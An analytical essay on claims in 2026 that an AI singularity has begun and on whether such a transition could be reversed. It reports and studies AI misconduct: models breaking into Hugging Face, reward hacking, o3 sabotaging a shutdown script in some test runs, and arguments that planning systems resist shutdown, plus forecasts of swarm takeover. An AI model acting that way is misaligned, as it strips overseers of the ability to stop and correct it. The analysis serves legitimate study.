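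Observers have to infer improvements from papers, experiments and new models, and some of these turn out not to be improvements. OpenAI, for example, withdrew three of its 722 mathematical manuscripts the day after releasing them, because of a sign error.

Real observers, however, can use evidence besides timing. An AI company can look at how its researchers made an improvement and how much of the work AI did. If AI had done all the work on that improvement and the next, the company wouldn't have to infer a feedback loop from the time between them. Li and colleagues accept that their limit doesn't apply to observers with such extra information.

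The delay matters for anyone who plans to act only on clear evidence. Shivam reports that in July 2026 more than 1,100 researchers at leading AI companies asked governments to prepare ways to slow AI development, in case automated research begins to compound faster than institutions can track. In the 5 per cent example, a government that waited for the ideal observer to reach a conclusion would lose more than half the available time before acting.

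Knowing that progress is accelerating also isn't enough to tell when it will peak. If each improvement doubles capability, the average time left until the model reaches infinity is always 4.2 times the current average wait for a doubling. There is a 90% chance that the actual time is between 2.1 and 7.1 times that wait. Even someone who knows every number in the model would face the same relative uncertainty near the end as at the beginning.

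### The shape of METR's curve

Observers outside the companies often look for acceleration in data from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of the longest tasks the model completes at least half the time, based on how long they take a human expert. By Shivam's account, time horizons rose from about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 to about twelve hours in early 2026. That is a 180-fold increase, or a doubling roughly every three months.

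In 2025, after METR added OpenAI's GPT-5 to its data, commentators argued online about whether a hyperbola fits the time horizons better than an exponential curve. The difference matters because a hyperbola becomes infinite at a definite date. The first comparison fitted the hyperbola to the time horizons themselves but the exponential curve to their logarithms. It strongly favoured the hyperbola, with a total squared error of about 0.21 against 1.29, but errors measured on different scales can't be compared directly.

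That gave the hyperbola an unfair advantage. Missing a four-minute horizon by half is an error of two minutes, while missing a two-hour horizon by half is an error of an hour. Fitting a curve to the horizons themselves therefore pulls it towards the longest ones, while fitting it to their logarithms treats the two misses as equally bad. If the comparison then measures errors in hours, a curve fitted to hours will tend to win. When a critic fitted the exponential curve in the same way as the hyperbola, the exponential's error fell to 0.11, about half the hyperbola's. The exponential also won when the critic fitted both curves to logarithms. The hyperbola's original advocate checked this and agreed.

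The hyperbolas became infinite on 6 November 2025, 6 May 2026 or 15 November 2026, depending on how abruptly they rose. All three dates have passed, and time horizons are still finite.

However, the correction didn't establish that progress is exponential. A double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially, fitted the same data almost equally well and predicted much faster progress. An S-shaped curve, which flattens out, also fitted well and predicted much slower progress. One would expect this from the cube-root law, because leading models arrive as a small number of large steps, which give an observer the least evidence.

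METR's measure would also be a doubtful sign of the singularity even if the curve were clear. An infinite time horizon would mean that a model could finish tasks of any length at least half the time, if they were the kinds METR sets, which are mostly in software. It wouldn't show that the model could choose a promising research question or was building its successor.

### Signs in the economy

The economist William Nordhaus looked for acceleration in the whole economy. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, a 2015 working paper published in a journal in 2021, he examined whether improvements in computing could make economic growth speed up without limit. The answer depends mainly on how easily information can replace other things people buy and use.

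Suppose the price of computing halves. If people respond by buying three times as much, they spend 50 per cent more on it than before, and computing becomes a larger part of the economy. As the price keeps falling, this fast-improving part increasingly determines how fast the whole economy grows. If people buy only one and a half times as much, their spending on computing falls by a quarter. Computing then becomes a smaller part of the economy even as it improves, and growth depends increasingly on things that improve slowly, such as housing and haircuts.

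Nordhaus proposed tests that anyone with national statistics can repeat. If a singularity is approaching, information should take a rising share of spending, productivity should grow ever faster, and the owners of capital should receive a rising share of income. Most of the tests came out negative, and Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near.

His data end before companies began to use current AI models, so the result is weak evidence about 2026. The tests are still useful because they don't depend on AI companies' reports about themselves, but they would probably detect a change late. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* points out that even a rapid intelligence explosion inside the companies could take far longer to change daily life, since other firms would have to reorganise their work and workers would have to decide when to trust the systems.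 A negative result therefore can't rule out a self-improvement loop that started last month. A positive result would also need checking, because capital's share of income can rise for other reasons, such as weaker competition between firms.

### The declarations of January to August 2026

The best-known claims about the singularity in those months were not all the same claim:

| Who | When | What he said |
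|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | From January, and again on 22 July | "We are in the Singularity" |
| Jensen Huang | 23 March | AGI has effectively been achieved |
| Demis Hassabis | 20 May | Humanity is in the "foothills of the singularity" |
| Sam Altman | 25 July | "We are now, like, in the singularity" |

Only Musk and Altman declared that the singularity had arrived. Huang's claim was about AGI, and according to The Week he later dismissed talk of the singularity as "made up". Hassabis, then running Google DeepMind, called the progress of AI agents a dress rehearsal for the real thing. The word "foothills" leaves open how far off the singularity is, and Marcus, who rejected the other claims, called it the safer word.

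Altman didn't define "singularity," and journalists interpreted it differently. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (ABC News, 2026) took him to mean that AI could now improve itself. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, took him to mean that AI surpasses people. The Week took him to mean that people can no longer keep up with how quickly AI improves itself. Altman's remark is consistent with all three interpretations, but each would need different evidence.

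Altman also said that no single moment had been the tipping point, according to The News' *Why Sam Altman thinks AI singularity isn't as 'terrifying'*. This agrees with his 2025 essay, but it makes the claim that the singularity is here very hard to test. As Quiroz-Gutierrez observes, if the change is gradual and daily life stays normal, people can treat each new thing AI does as another sign of the singularity. To make the claim testable, Altman would have to say what people should expect to see if the singularity weren't here.

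Musk did offer a reason when he repeated his claim, writing that AI "is already superhuman at many things". That is true, but Deep Blue was already superhuman at chess, so Musk would need to say which abilities matter and why they amount to a singularity.

### The replies

When asked whether he thought the singularity had arrived, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, answered, "No, and nor does Altman." As evidence, he cited Altman's statement a month earlier that AI might be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by March 2028. If the singularity requires AI to take over its own development, Altman was predicting that it was still nearly two years away. This is a strong reply to anyone who took Altman to mean runaway self-improvement, but it doesn't show that he was insincere. He might have been using the old word for something much milder, like the gradual change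 he had described in 2025.

TechCentral's *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* (2026) reports that the argument was partly about the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI took days to trace to its own models. James Barrat, who has written about the dangers of AI for years, agreed with Altman and said AI had already "slipped from our control".

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, of Cambridge's Centre for the Future of Intelligence, told Fortune (2026) that the models were still pursuing the goal they were given, but in an unexpected way. Researchers call this reward hacking, getting a good score by gaming the test. Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group told Quiroz-Gutierrez that in a real singularity AI would set its own goals and be able to sustain itself, neither of which had happened.

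Ó hÉigeartaigh was right that the incident was no awakening. But neither Good's argument nor the growth models require machines to choose their own goals. A company could tell its AI to build a better AI, and this could lead to runaway self-improvement even if every system involved pursued exactly that goal. Jackson's test therefore includes a requirement that the capability account doesn't. A better reason to discount the incident, which TechCentral also gives, is that the agent didn't build a successor. Still, OpenAI took days to identify its own models, which shows that a company may not know at once what its systems have done.

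Marcus took the possible definitions in turn:

- **Progress beyond human control.** He replied that people can still switch the systems off, and that greed is the main reason they don't.
- **People merging with AI,** as Kurzweil predicted. This clearly hasn't happened.
- **The limit of foresight.** Marcus thought people could still see ahead, though he gave little argument for it.
- **Good's ultraintelligent machine.** Marcus called the idea that it exists laughable, and cited his list of ten tasks.

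This is the right way to test an undefined claim and the most useful part of Marcus's reply. His other evidence, that employers who boasted of replacing staff with AI have been quietly rehiring, is weaker. It suggests that they overestimated AI in those jobs, but an AI that handles customers badly could still be good at AI research. He also left out the definition of the singularity hardest to dismiss, a self-improvement loop that has started but not yet gone far.

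Bostrom came closest to judging whether recursive self-improvement had begun. He saw its "first stirrings", but thought that the systems of the time lacked continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after training. Using one was like working with a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". The limitation is real but may not be decisive, since a company can train a new model on what it learned from the last one. Progress would then happen between models rather than within each one.

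Agreeing on a definition doesn't settle the matter either. TechCentral asked two South African experts, who both used recursive self-improvement as the test. Steven Boykey Sidley, a partner at Bridge Capital, thought the singularity had begun, because Claude would design and write the next version of Claude with people involved only "at the edges". Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist at the University of the Witwatersrand, did not accept that conclusion. Sidley's main evidence was a prediction. Deciding between them would require knowing how much of the work of AI development AI was already doing and whether that was speeding up progress.

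### How much AI contributes to its own development

In July 2025 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held a workshop on this problem. *When AI Builds AI*, by Newman, Khan and colleagues, reports that some observers see AI's growing role in research as a sign that full automation is coming, while others see it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools; both groups can cite the same figures.

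Companies most often quote the share of their code that AI writes. At Google it rose from 25 per cent of new code in October 2024 to 50 per cent a year later and 75 per cent in 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*. Anthropic said AI wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that goes into its products. These figures can't exceed 100 per cent, so they will stop rising even if progress speeds up. They also count lines of code rather than the value of the work. If writing code takes up 40 per cent of a research project, even instant coding would make the project only about 1.7 times as fast.

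The share of code that AI writes may reveal little about whether AI progress is speeding up. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI was writing most of its production code. Its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026).

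This is among the best evidence against the declarations, because it measures the speed of progress as well as AI's share of the work. An AI company also has more to gain from announcing an acceleration than from denying one. But a steady trend doesn't prove that AI contributed nothing. If ideas were getting harder to find, AI may have kept progress from slowing. And an acceleration as mild as in the 5 per cent example would be hard to see in a few months of data from one company.

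Within weeks Google DeepMind's new chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, appeared to take a different view. In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, The News International reported. The two statements can both be true if he meant only that AI helps to build its successors. AI could do much of that work without changing the pace of progress, just as a factory can replace half its workers with machines and make the same number of cars. Things may also have changed since October, as the company released four models in the seven weeks to 18 November. But the report deserves more weight until Google DeepMind publishes newer figures, because only the report came with measurements.

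OpenAI measures how long its AI agents run. Li and colleagues cite its figure for mid-August 2026, which was 3.1 agent-workdays for every day a person worked in its research organisation. How much this adds to the research workforce depends on how much an agent achieves in that time. If an agent-workday contributes as much as a tenth of a researcher's day, 3.1 of them add 31 per cent to the workforce rather than quadrupling it, and if agents mostly repeat one another's work, they add less. OpenAI noted that computing power had grown over the same period and that human steering still mattered. The figure could become more informative over time, but only if OpenAI also measured what the agents achieved.

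Anthropic has tried to measure what its models can achieve. In one internal test, its Mythos Preview model made training code run about 52 times faster, compared with about 4 times for a skilled person. In another, Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety and closed 97 per cent of the gap between the starting score and the best possible score. Two human researchers had closed 23 per cent of it in about a week.

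These results are closer to AI research than anything in METR's data or the code figures. But people chose the safety problem and wrote the scoring rules, and gains in code speed are easy to measure. Researchers do much of their work without a score to check whether they are right. Anthropic acknowledged that its models are still much weaker at choosing their own goals, and wrote that recursive self-improvement "is not inevitable". Axios reported that people across the industry still choose research goals, validate results and oversee the computing infrastructure.

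Anyone can check release dates, but they can be a misleading measure. Anthropic took 444 days to get from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4, then 186 days to its next leading model and 73 to the one after. Each gap was about 40 per cent as long as the one before. If that had continued, Anthropic would have released infinitely many models within about 49 days of the last of these. Instead the gap levelled off at an average of about 60 days in 2026. Shivam adds that companies decide what counts as a new version partly for marketing reasons, so shorter gaps may mean smaller improvements.

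The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids that problem by combining many tests into one scale that doesn't depend on what companies call their models. Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, five points above the previous best. A gain of that size would have taken about four months at the earlier rate, and Epoch AI judged the new score to be ahead of the trend. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched it a week later.

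One or two models above a trend are too few to distinguish acceleration from luck. Even a lasting acceleration wouldn't reveal its cause, because more chips, more researchers and AI systems that are better at AI research would all raise the index, and only the last is recursive self-improvement. The scale is also a statistical construction with no natural unit, so a steady rise in points might correspond to either a steady or an accelerating rise in the ability to do AI research.

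A company could directly measure how much AI is speeding up its own progress, which the declarations only assumed. It could randomly assign similar research projects to teams with the newest model and teams with last year's, then compare their progress. If the newer model's advantage grew with each generation, that would be evidence that the loop was getting stronger. The trial would miss projects that only the newest model made possible, and a company in a race would be reluctant to hold half its teams back.

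## Whether the transition could be reversed

Many definitions of the singularity, including Kurzweil's from 2005, describe it as irreversible. This could be a prediction, which would need evidence, or a stipulation that nothing counts as a singularity if people can undo it.

The definition of death raises the same problem. American law defines death partly as the irreversible loss of heartbeat and breathing, but that wording doesn't affect whether a person can be revived. If a doctor restarts a patient's heart, people conclude that the patient hadn't died. Similarly, if engineers stopped a runaway self-improvement loop, defenders of the stipulation could reply that it had never been a singularity. This protects the definition, but it also requires anyone declaring a singularity to show that nobody can reverse it, which Musk didn't do when he said "We are in the Singularity."

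Some doctors distinguish *irreversible* from *permanent*. If the heart of a patient who has refused resuscitation stops, doctors might be able to restart it in the first few minutes, but they won't try. The loss of heartbeat is then permanent, though not yet irreversible. Several arguments that people couldn't undo the singularity show only that it would be permanent, because those who could undo it would choose not to.

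### Four things that might be undone

People who ask whether the singularity could be reversed may have any of four things in mind:

| What people might undo | What undoing it would take | Account for which it is decisive |
|---|---|---|
| The machines' operation | Switching them off and keeping them off | Foresight account |
| The knowledge and the model weights | Destroying every copy and forgetting how to make another | Capability account |
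| Dependence on the machines | Taking back the work and the decisions | Social singularity |
| The belief that machines are superior | Changing people's minds | Recognition account |

A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. On the capability account, switching off a superintelligence wouldn't reverse the transition, because its owners could switch it back on and it would be as capable as before. Supporters of this account who define the singularity by the self-improvement loop are an exception, because the loop stops when the computers are switched off.

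On the foresight account, once the superhuman minds stop running, forecasters are again mostly predicting other people, though they must also guess whether anyone will restart the machines. A social singularity lasts as long as companies, schools and governments remain organised around AI, even if the expectation that caused it has faded.

Control of AI, opinions about its abilities, and dependence on it can each change without the others. A government could seize every data centre without changing anyone's opinion about whether machines are better at mathematics. People could also stop trusting AI and still be unable to run a hospital without it.

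### Switching the machines off

Marcus wrote in 2026 that people can "perfectly well shut this stuff off", and several events that year support him. Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, then restored access, according to Fortune (2026). *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare, leaders warn*, in The Straits Times, reports that OpenAI paused its own testing after its models broke into Hugging Face. Marcus adds that a person had started that test and that a physical firewall would have prevented the break-in.

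In each case, however, the company wanted to stop or agreed to, and the models did nothing to prevent it. The usual argument for irreversibility is about systems that would resist being shut down. A system that plans ahead will usually achieve less of its goal if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent this, whatever the goal is and even if nobody gave it a wish to survive. Russell's example is a robot that can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. If the system also plans better than the people trying to switch it off, it will probably prevent them from doing so.

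The argument fails if developers can build systems that accept being switched off, and the evidence on this is mixed. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave OpenAI's o3 mathematics problems and warned it that the computer would shut down partway through. The model sabotaged the shutdown script in 7 of 100 runs, despite an instruction to allow the shutdown. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that the sabotage disappeared when the instructions made clear that the shutdown took priority over the problems. This suggests confusion about the task more than a drive to survive, but such confusion could still interfere with a shutdown.

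A group of AI agents may be hard to stop even if no single agent protects itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), described the agents that attacked Hugging Face as sacrificing themselves for the success of the group. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers). No single switch would then turn the swarm off, and people would have to remove the software from millions of machines faster than it spread. This is a forecast, and the swarm that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 did nothing on this scale.

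Even a botnet needs chips and electricity. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Klainerman (2026) describes truly autonomous self-improvement as needing computing resources, power and data, but no continuing human help. At present, people supply all three resources. Hardware also needs constant attention. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, faults interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, so governments could stop the supply of new advanced chips by acting at very few places.

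This is the best argument that people could stop the machines, but it has two weaknesses. Machines wouldn't need robots to run power stations and chip factories if they could pay people to do it. And withdrawing chips becomes less effective if research continues. If AI training efficiency keeps doubling every 4.5 months, then after three years (eight doublings) a company could train an equally capable model with 1/256 of the computing power. Governments that restricted chips but not research would have to keep tightening the restrictions.

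### Copies that nobody can recall

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download and keep them. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up about one terabyte, so a copy fits on a portable drive. A government can outlaw possession of copies, but it can't know that it has found them all.

Developers have already published capable models, and Jedlička cites Meta's Llama models and those of the Chinese company DeepSeek as examples close to the frontier. The best closed models are available only through the developer's own service. The further the published models are behind the closed ones, the more capability people could still withdraw.

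Suppose the best open models are three months behind the best closed ones. If every company with a closed model deleted it tomorrow, the public would lose only three months of progress. If a closed model gained a dangerous new ability today and open models stayed three months behind, its developer and government would have about three months to recall it before people could download something equivalent.

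That delay would matter much more during an intelligence explosion. If AI progress became ten times as fast and open models still trailed by three months, the gap would equal two and a half years of progress at today's pace. The companies, which already have stronger models they haven't released, might also stop selling access to their best ones. Open weights are therefore a strong argument that people can't return to a world without capable AI, but a weaker argument that they couldn't recall the first superintelligence.

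People can lose the knowledge of how to build models. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that designing nuclear weapons depends on skills that nobody has fully written down, so if the world stopped making the weapons, it might gradually "uninvent" them. The United States lost this kind of knowledge about Fogbank, a secret warhead material. When officials needed more of it, they had kept few records of how to make it, most of the experts had left, and it took years to work out the process again.

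Training a leading AI model takes a lot of unwritten know-how, so the ability to do it could be easier to lose than it seems. But if the model's weights survive, someone who finds a copy in fifty years could run it with a suitable computer and some software, without help from the people who trained it. If the model is good at AI research, it might supply the lost know-how too.

According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk responded to Amodei's essay by saying that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them could delay a social upheaval, but it wouldn't stop recursive self-improvement, which doesn't require public release.

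### Control lost a little at a time

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control without any struggle over an off switch. Economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they depend on them. A government that relies on taxpayers and soldiers has reason to keep them reasonably content, and a company has to offer its workers something. If AI does the work, funds the state and produces the culture, people lose this source of influence. Changes in one area then speed up changes in the others, as when companies use their profits from AI to lobby for laws that favour its wider use.

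Joshua Krook, in *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025), likewise expects a "slow and irrevocable decline" of human autonomy (quoted in Jedlička). At some tipping point, people would lose control of society without any machine having seized it.

A series of reversible steps can be irreversible as a whole, partly because people lose skills they don't use. A hospital that lets AI read its scans can easily go back in the first year, but after twenty years it may have no one left who can read them. In a 2025 study of four Polish centres, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues found that after doctors got used to AI in colonoscopies, the share of unaided examinations in which they found precancerous growths fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent within months. The study wasn't a randomised trial. The doctors could presumably improve again with practice, but retraining a whole profession after its teachers had retired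 would be much harder.

The other reason is that people need economic and political power to take decisions back, and they have given that power up. According to Jedlička, Kulveit and colleagues assume that security forces equipped with AI would hold off a revolt. This is an argument that the process would be irreversible, not just permanent, because people might want to reverse it and be unable to.

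Dependence is often easy to undo early. Marcus cites a Wall Street Journal report that some executives want to hire people back after layoffs, while others say AI's costs and limitations mean they need more staff. Companies that rehire this soon can probably find people who still know how to do the work.

Jedlička thinks that social responses could halt or reverse the trajectory well before a tipping point. Hollywood's writers, for example, went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. He cites the historian Alex Roland, who wrote that technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. That is a good reply to the claim that disempowerment is inevitable, but it doesn't address whether people could reverse it afterwards. Jedlička accepts that control "could still be lost permanently". He also warns against survivorship bias, since escaping earlier technological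 traps doesn't guarantee that societies will escape this one. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether people would resist in time, rather than whether late resistance would work.

### The point of no return

In 2020 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, published *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* on the forum LessWrong. The date that matters, he argued, is the point of no return, when people trying to reduce the risk from AI lose most of their ability to do so. It may come years before machines visibly control anything. He gave three examples:

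- A company has a superhuman system safely locked up, but nobody knows how to make such systems safe, and rivals will soon build and release their own.
- Weaker AI systems have become so profitable that there is too much political opposition to slowing down.
- AI isn't very capable except at persuasion, but it has made public debate so tribal that governments can't take the risk seriously.

Every machine in the first example is still under control, and the third may not involve any machine that people would call intelligent. The point of no return therefore doesn't correspond to any level of capability, and it can come before the singularity, whichever account of the singularity is used.

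The earlier model in which each improvement raises capability by 5 per cent shows how people might miss the chance to slow the transition. In that model, capability reaches infinity after 16.8 months on average, and an ideal observer needs 9.7 months to be confident that progress is accelerating. Suppose that governments need ten months to agree on a slowdown and enforce it. To finish before month 16.8, they would have to start by month 6.8, almost three months before even the ideal observer could be confident of the acceleration.

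Kokotajlo's definition depends on whose influence counts. A campaigner might have lost all influence while a president could still order a shutdown. The definition also depends on what people believe, because those who wrongly conclude that the point has passed may stop trying, and their forecast will then look correct.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large international group of experts, uses a different concept, loss of control, which it defines as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. This definition also includes irreversibility, but in a weaker form, since there may be a path that nobody can see yet. The Hugging Face break-in doesn't meet the definition, because OpenAI traced the agents and stopped its tests. The first edition, from January 2025, separated active loss of control, in which systems work to evade people,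 from passive loss of control, in which people stop supervising systems because the systems seem trustworthy or too complicated. Gradual disempowerment is closer to the passive kind.

Passing the point of no return doesn't imply losing control of the system, or vice versa. In Kokotajlo's first example, the point of no return passes while the company still controls its system. A system might also escape and operate for a year before anyone finds a clear way to stop it.

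### Competition and the proposals to slow down

Competition may keep people from stopping even if they know how. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes AI companies as increasingly agreed that they may need to slow down, but unable to risk doing so alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Suppose each of two companies values racing alone at 4, both slowing at 3, both racing at 1 and slowing alone at 0. Racing gets a company 4 instead of 3 if its rival slows, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival races. Both companies therefore race and get 1 each, though they would each have got 3 if both had slowed.

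But the race may instead be what game theorists call a stag hunt. If racing is dangerous for the winner too, racing alone might be worth only 2. Each company then prefers to slow down if its rival does, and races only if it expects the rival to race. Getting both to slow down would mainly take trust and a way to check that each has done so, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma someone has to change the payoffs, for example with penalties.

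The July 2026 petition "Pacing the Frontier" is probably best read as a request for a way to check AI development. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed it by 28 July, according to Metz and Ghaffary in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta's superintelligence laboratory. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In the text, which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they add that the world currently lacks these tools. They did not ask anyone to pause, as Shivam notes in *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*. One signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, wrote that "no individual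 actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

Altman didn't sign, but said companies might have to slow down in a way that didn't feel like collusion. In September, the New York State Assembly (2026) published a letter from state lawmakers calling on the companies to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" at once. But competitors that agree to limit what they produce may be breaking competition law, and Amodei wrote that some kinds of coordination would need government support.

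Amodei's plan begins with outside evaluators working inside each company with much the same access as employees. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for the others, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. This is some evidence that the companies are in a stag hunt, though admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a lead. Governments have been less willing. President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", and Chinese leader Xi Jinping called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook", according to the commentator Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. If both leaders believe the winner takes everything, they are in a prisoner's dilemma.

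Timing is another difficulty. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter called for a six-month pause but had no effect on the industry's pace, according to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*. Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense then, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He now believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is a reasonable argument for slowing down late, but waiting for models that are more useful to study may leave less time to use the results before Kokotajlo's point of no return.

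In November, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposes legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement but calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Only "infeasible" concerns reversibility. His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he thinks people can build it safely. The last two are reasons for not wanting to stop, and he adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely.

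Pachocki made the most specific proposal on 22 November. He wants developers to agree on limits that they won't cross until they are better at understanding and monitoring their models. He would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives OpenAI's figures for the logarithm of perplexity. Assuming natural logarithms, which are usual, they convert as follows:

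| Model or stage | Log-perplexity | As uncertain as a choice between |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 equally likely tokens |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 |
| Model that began producing major mathematical results | 0.76 | 2.1 |
| Range in which Pachocki expects new transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 |

Large changes in ability can follow small changes in perplexity, and Pachocki said that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which perplexity. That is a good reason to set a limit before the next ability appears. Pachocki expects that AI could help produce an "avalanche" of advances in training methods as soon as 2027.

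Perplexity also misses much of the recent progress in AI. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's models barely improved on it between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Most progress in those years came from training after the first stage, including training models to reason. A limit set just below GPT-4's perplexity would have allowed nearly all of it. Pachocki didn't say what the first limit should be, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. He also didn't specify the safety milestone or who would verify it, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

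In his post about the Riemann proof, published the same day, Alexandr Wang found it hard to imagine people keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", or over a superintelligence 1,000 times smarter than they are. But TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* reports that he also called it lazy to treat superintelligence as inevitable, rejected any "handover" of society to AI, and thought a good future possible if the industry left its "default path". Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* summarised the post as a warning that humanity was approaching a point of no return. The summary is fair because Wang wrote that what people do over the next year will have great consequences, which implies that they can still change the outcome.

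All these proposals are meant to prevent or delay a transition, and none would reverse one. Pachocki's limits define when developers should stop, but don't require them to withdraw a model that has already passed. If the proposals succeed, they will show that people could avoid the singularity, but it could still be irreversible once it happened.

### Taking the judgement back

On the recognition account, the transition would be easy to reverse in principle, because people would only have to change their minds, as they have about AI before. In 1958 the New York Times reported that the American navy expected the perceptron, an early learning machine, to walk, talk and be conscious of its existence. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a report so critical of AI's progress that Britain cut most of its funding for the field. Expert systems, programs that applied rules taken from human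 specialists, revived enthusiasm in the 1980s, but it collapsed again by the end of the decade.

These episodes are weak precedents for withdrawing recognition, though, because few people in 1958 or 1985 thought machines had already surpassed them. Optimists thought machines soon would, and gave up that expectation when the machines fell short. The episodes are better evidence that the expectations behind a social singularity can collapse.

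People find a defeat much harder to take back. Since Kasparov's loss, nobody has seriously argued that the best chess player might be a person again, partly because anyone can repeat the experiment with a free program on a phone. Go is a harder test, because in 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a program far stronger than any professional. Pelrine used a trick, discovered by another program, that exploited a blind spot in how KataGo judged large encircled groups of stones. People learned that the machine was less reliable than they had thought, but they didn't conclude that humans were better at Go after all.

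A general judgement that machines have surpassed people would be less stable than the same judgement about chess, because no single contest could be rerun to confirm it, and a scandal or a few well-publicised failures could change people's minds.

Suppose most people judge, with good reason, that machines have surpassed them. Fifty years later, after a long campaign to describe AI as just a tool, most people deny it, although the machines are as capable as ever and still run the hospitals. Whether the singularity has been undone depends on whether it is an event or a condition under the recognition account. A divorce ends the condition of being married but doesn't change the fact that the wedding, an event, took place.

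People who call the singularity irreversible usually mean that humans could no longer recover their earlier position in the world. That depends much more on whether the AI systems keep running, whether their weights still exist and how much people rely on them than on public opinion. Treating the singularity as a recognition threshold doesn't capture this meaning. If recognition is an event, it is irreversible only in the sense that every past event is. If it is a condition, a successful publicity campaign can end the singularity without changing any machine.

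### How much of the black hole is an argument

The event horizon is the most popular image for irreversibility. Musk said in February 2025 that people were "on the event horizon of the singularity", and four months later Altman said they had passed it. Klainerman takes the horizon to mean the point at which a system can improve itself autonomously, and doubts that anyone has reached it. In his view, existing systems improve particular components under human direction, which is very different from a self-sustaining process.

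The arguments about AI support some parts of the event horizon analogy much better than others. The best supported is that the crossing could happen without any visible sign. Kokotajlo's examples show how people could lose their influence while everything looked normal, and the statistics of detection show how an acceleration could be well under way before anyone could be confident of it.

The claim that the transition would be irreversible has only partial support. The structure of space-time prevents anything from leaving a black hole, whatever anyone decides. The nearest equivalent in AI is a published model, because no decision can bring back every copy. Competition and greed might keep people from reversing the transition, but they wouldn't make reversal impossible. A superintelligence that prevented people from switching it off would make the transition irreversible, but whether it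 did so would depend on how its developers had built it.

No argument about AI shows that losing control of the machines must lead to a single outcome, in the way that every path inside a black hole leads to the centre. People who could no longer control them might be anything from extinct to well looked after. Bostrom thought in 1998 that the result would probably depend on the values the first superintelligence had been given by its makers.

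People can move the point of no return by preparing, whereas an astronaut can't move an event horizon by building a better rocket. In the 5 per cent example, governments with tools that worked in three months instead of ten could wait until month 13.8, about four months after the ideal observer's warning.
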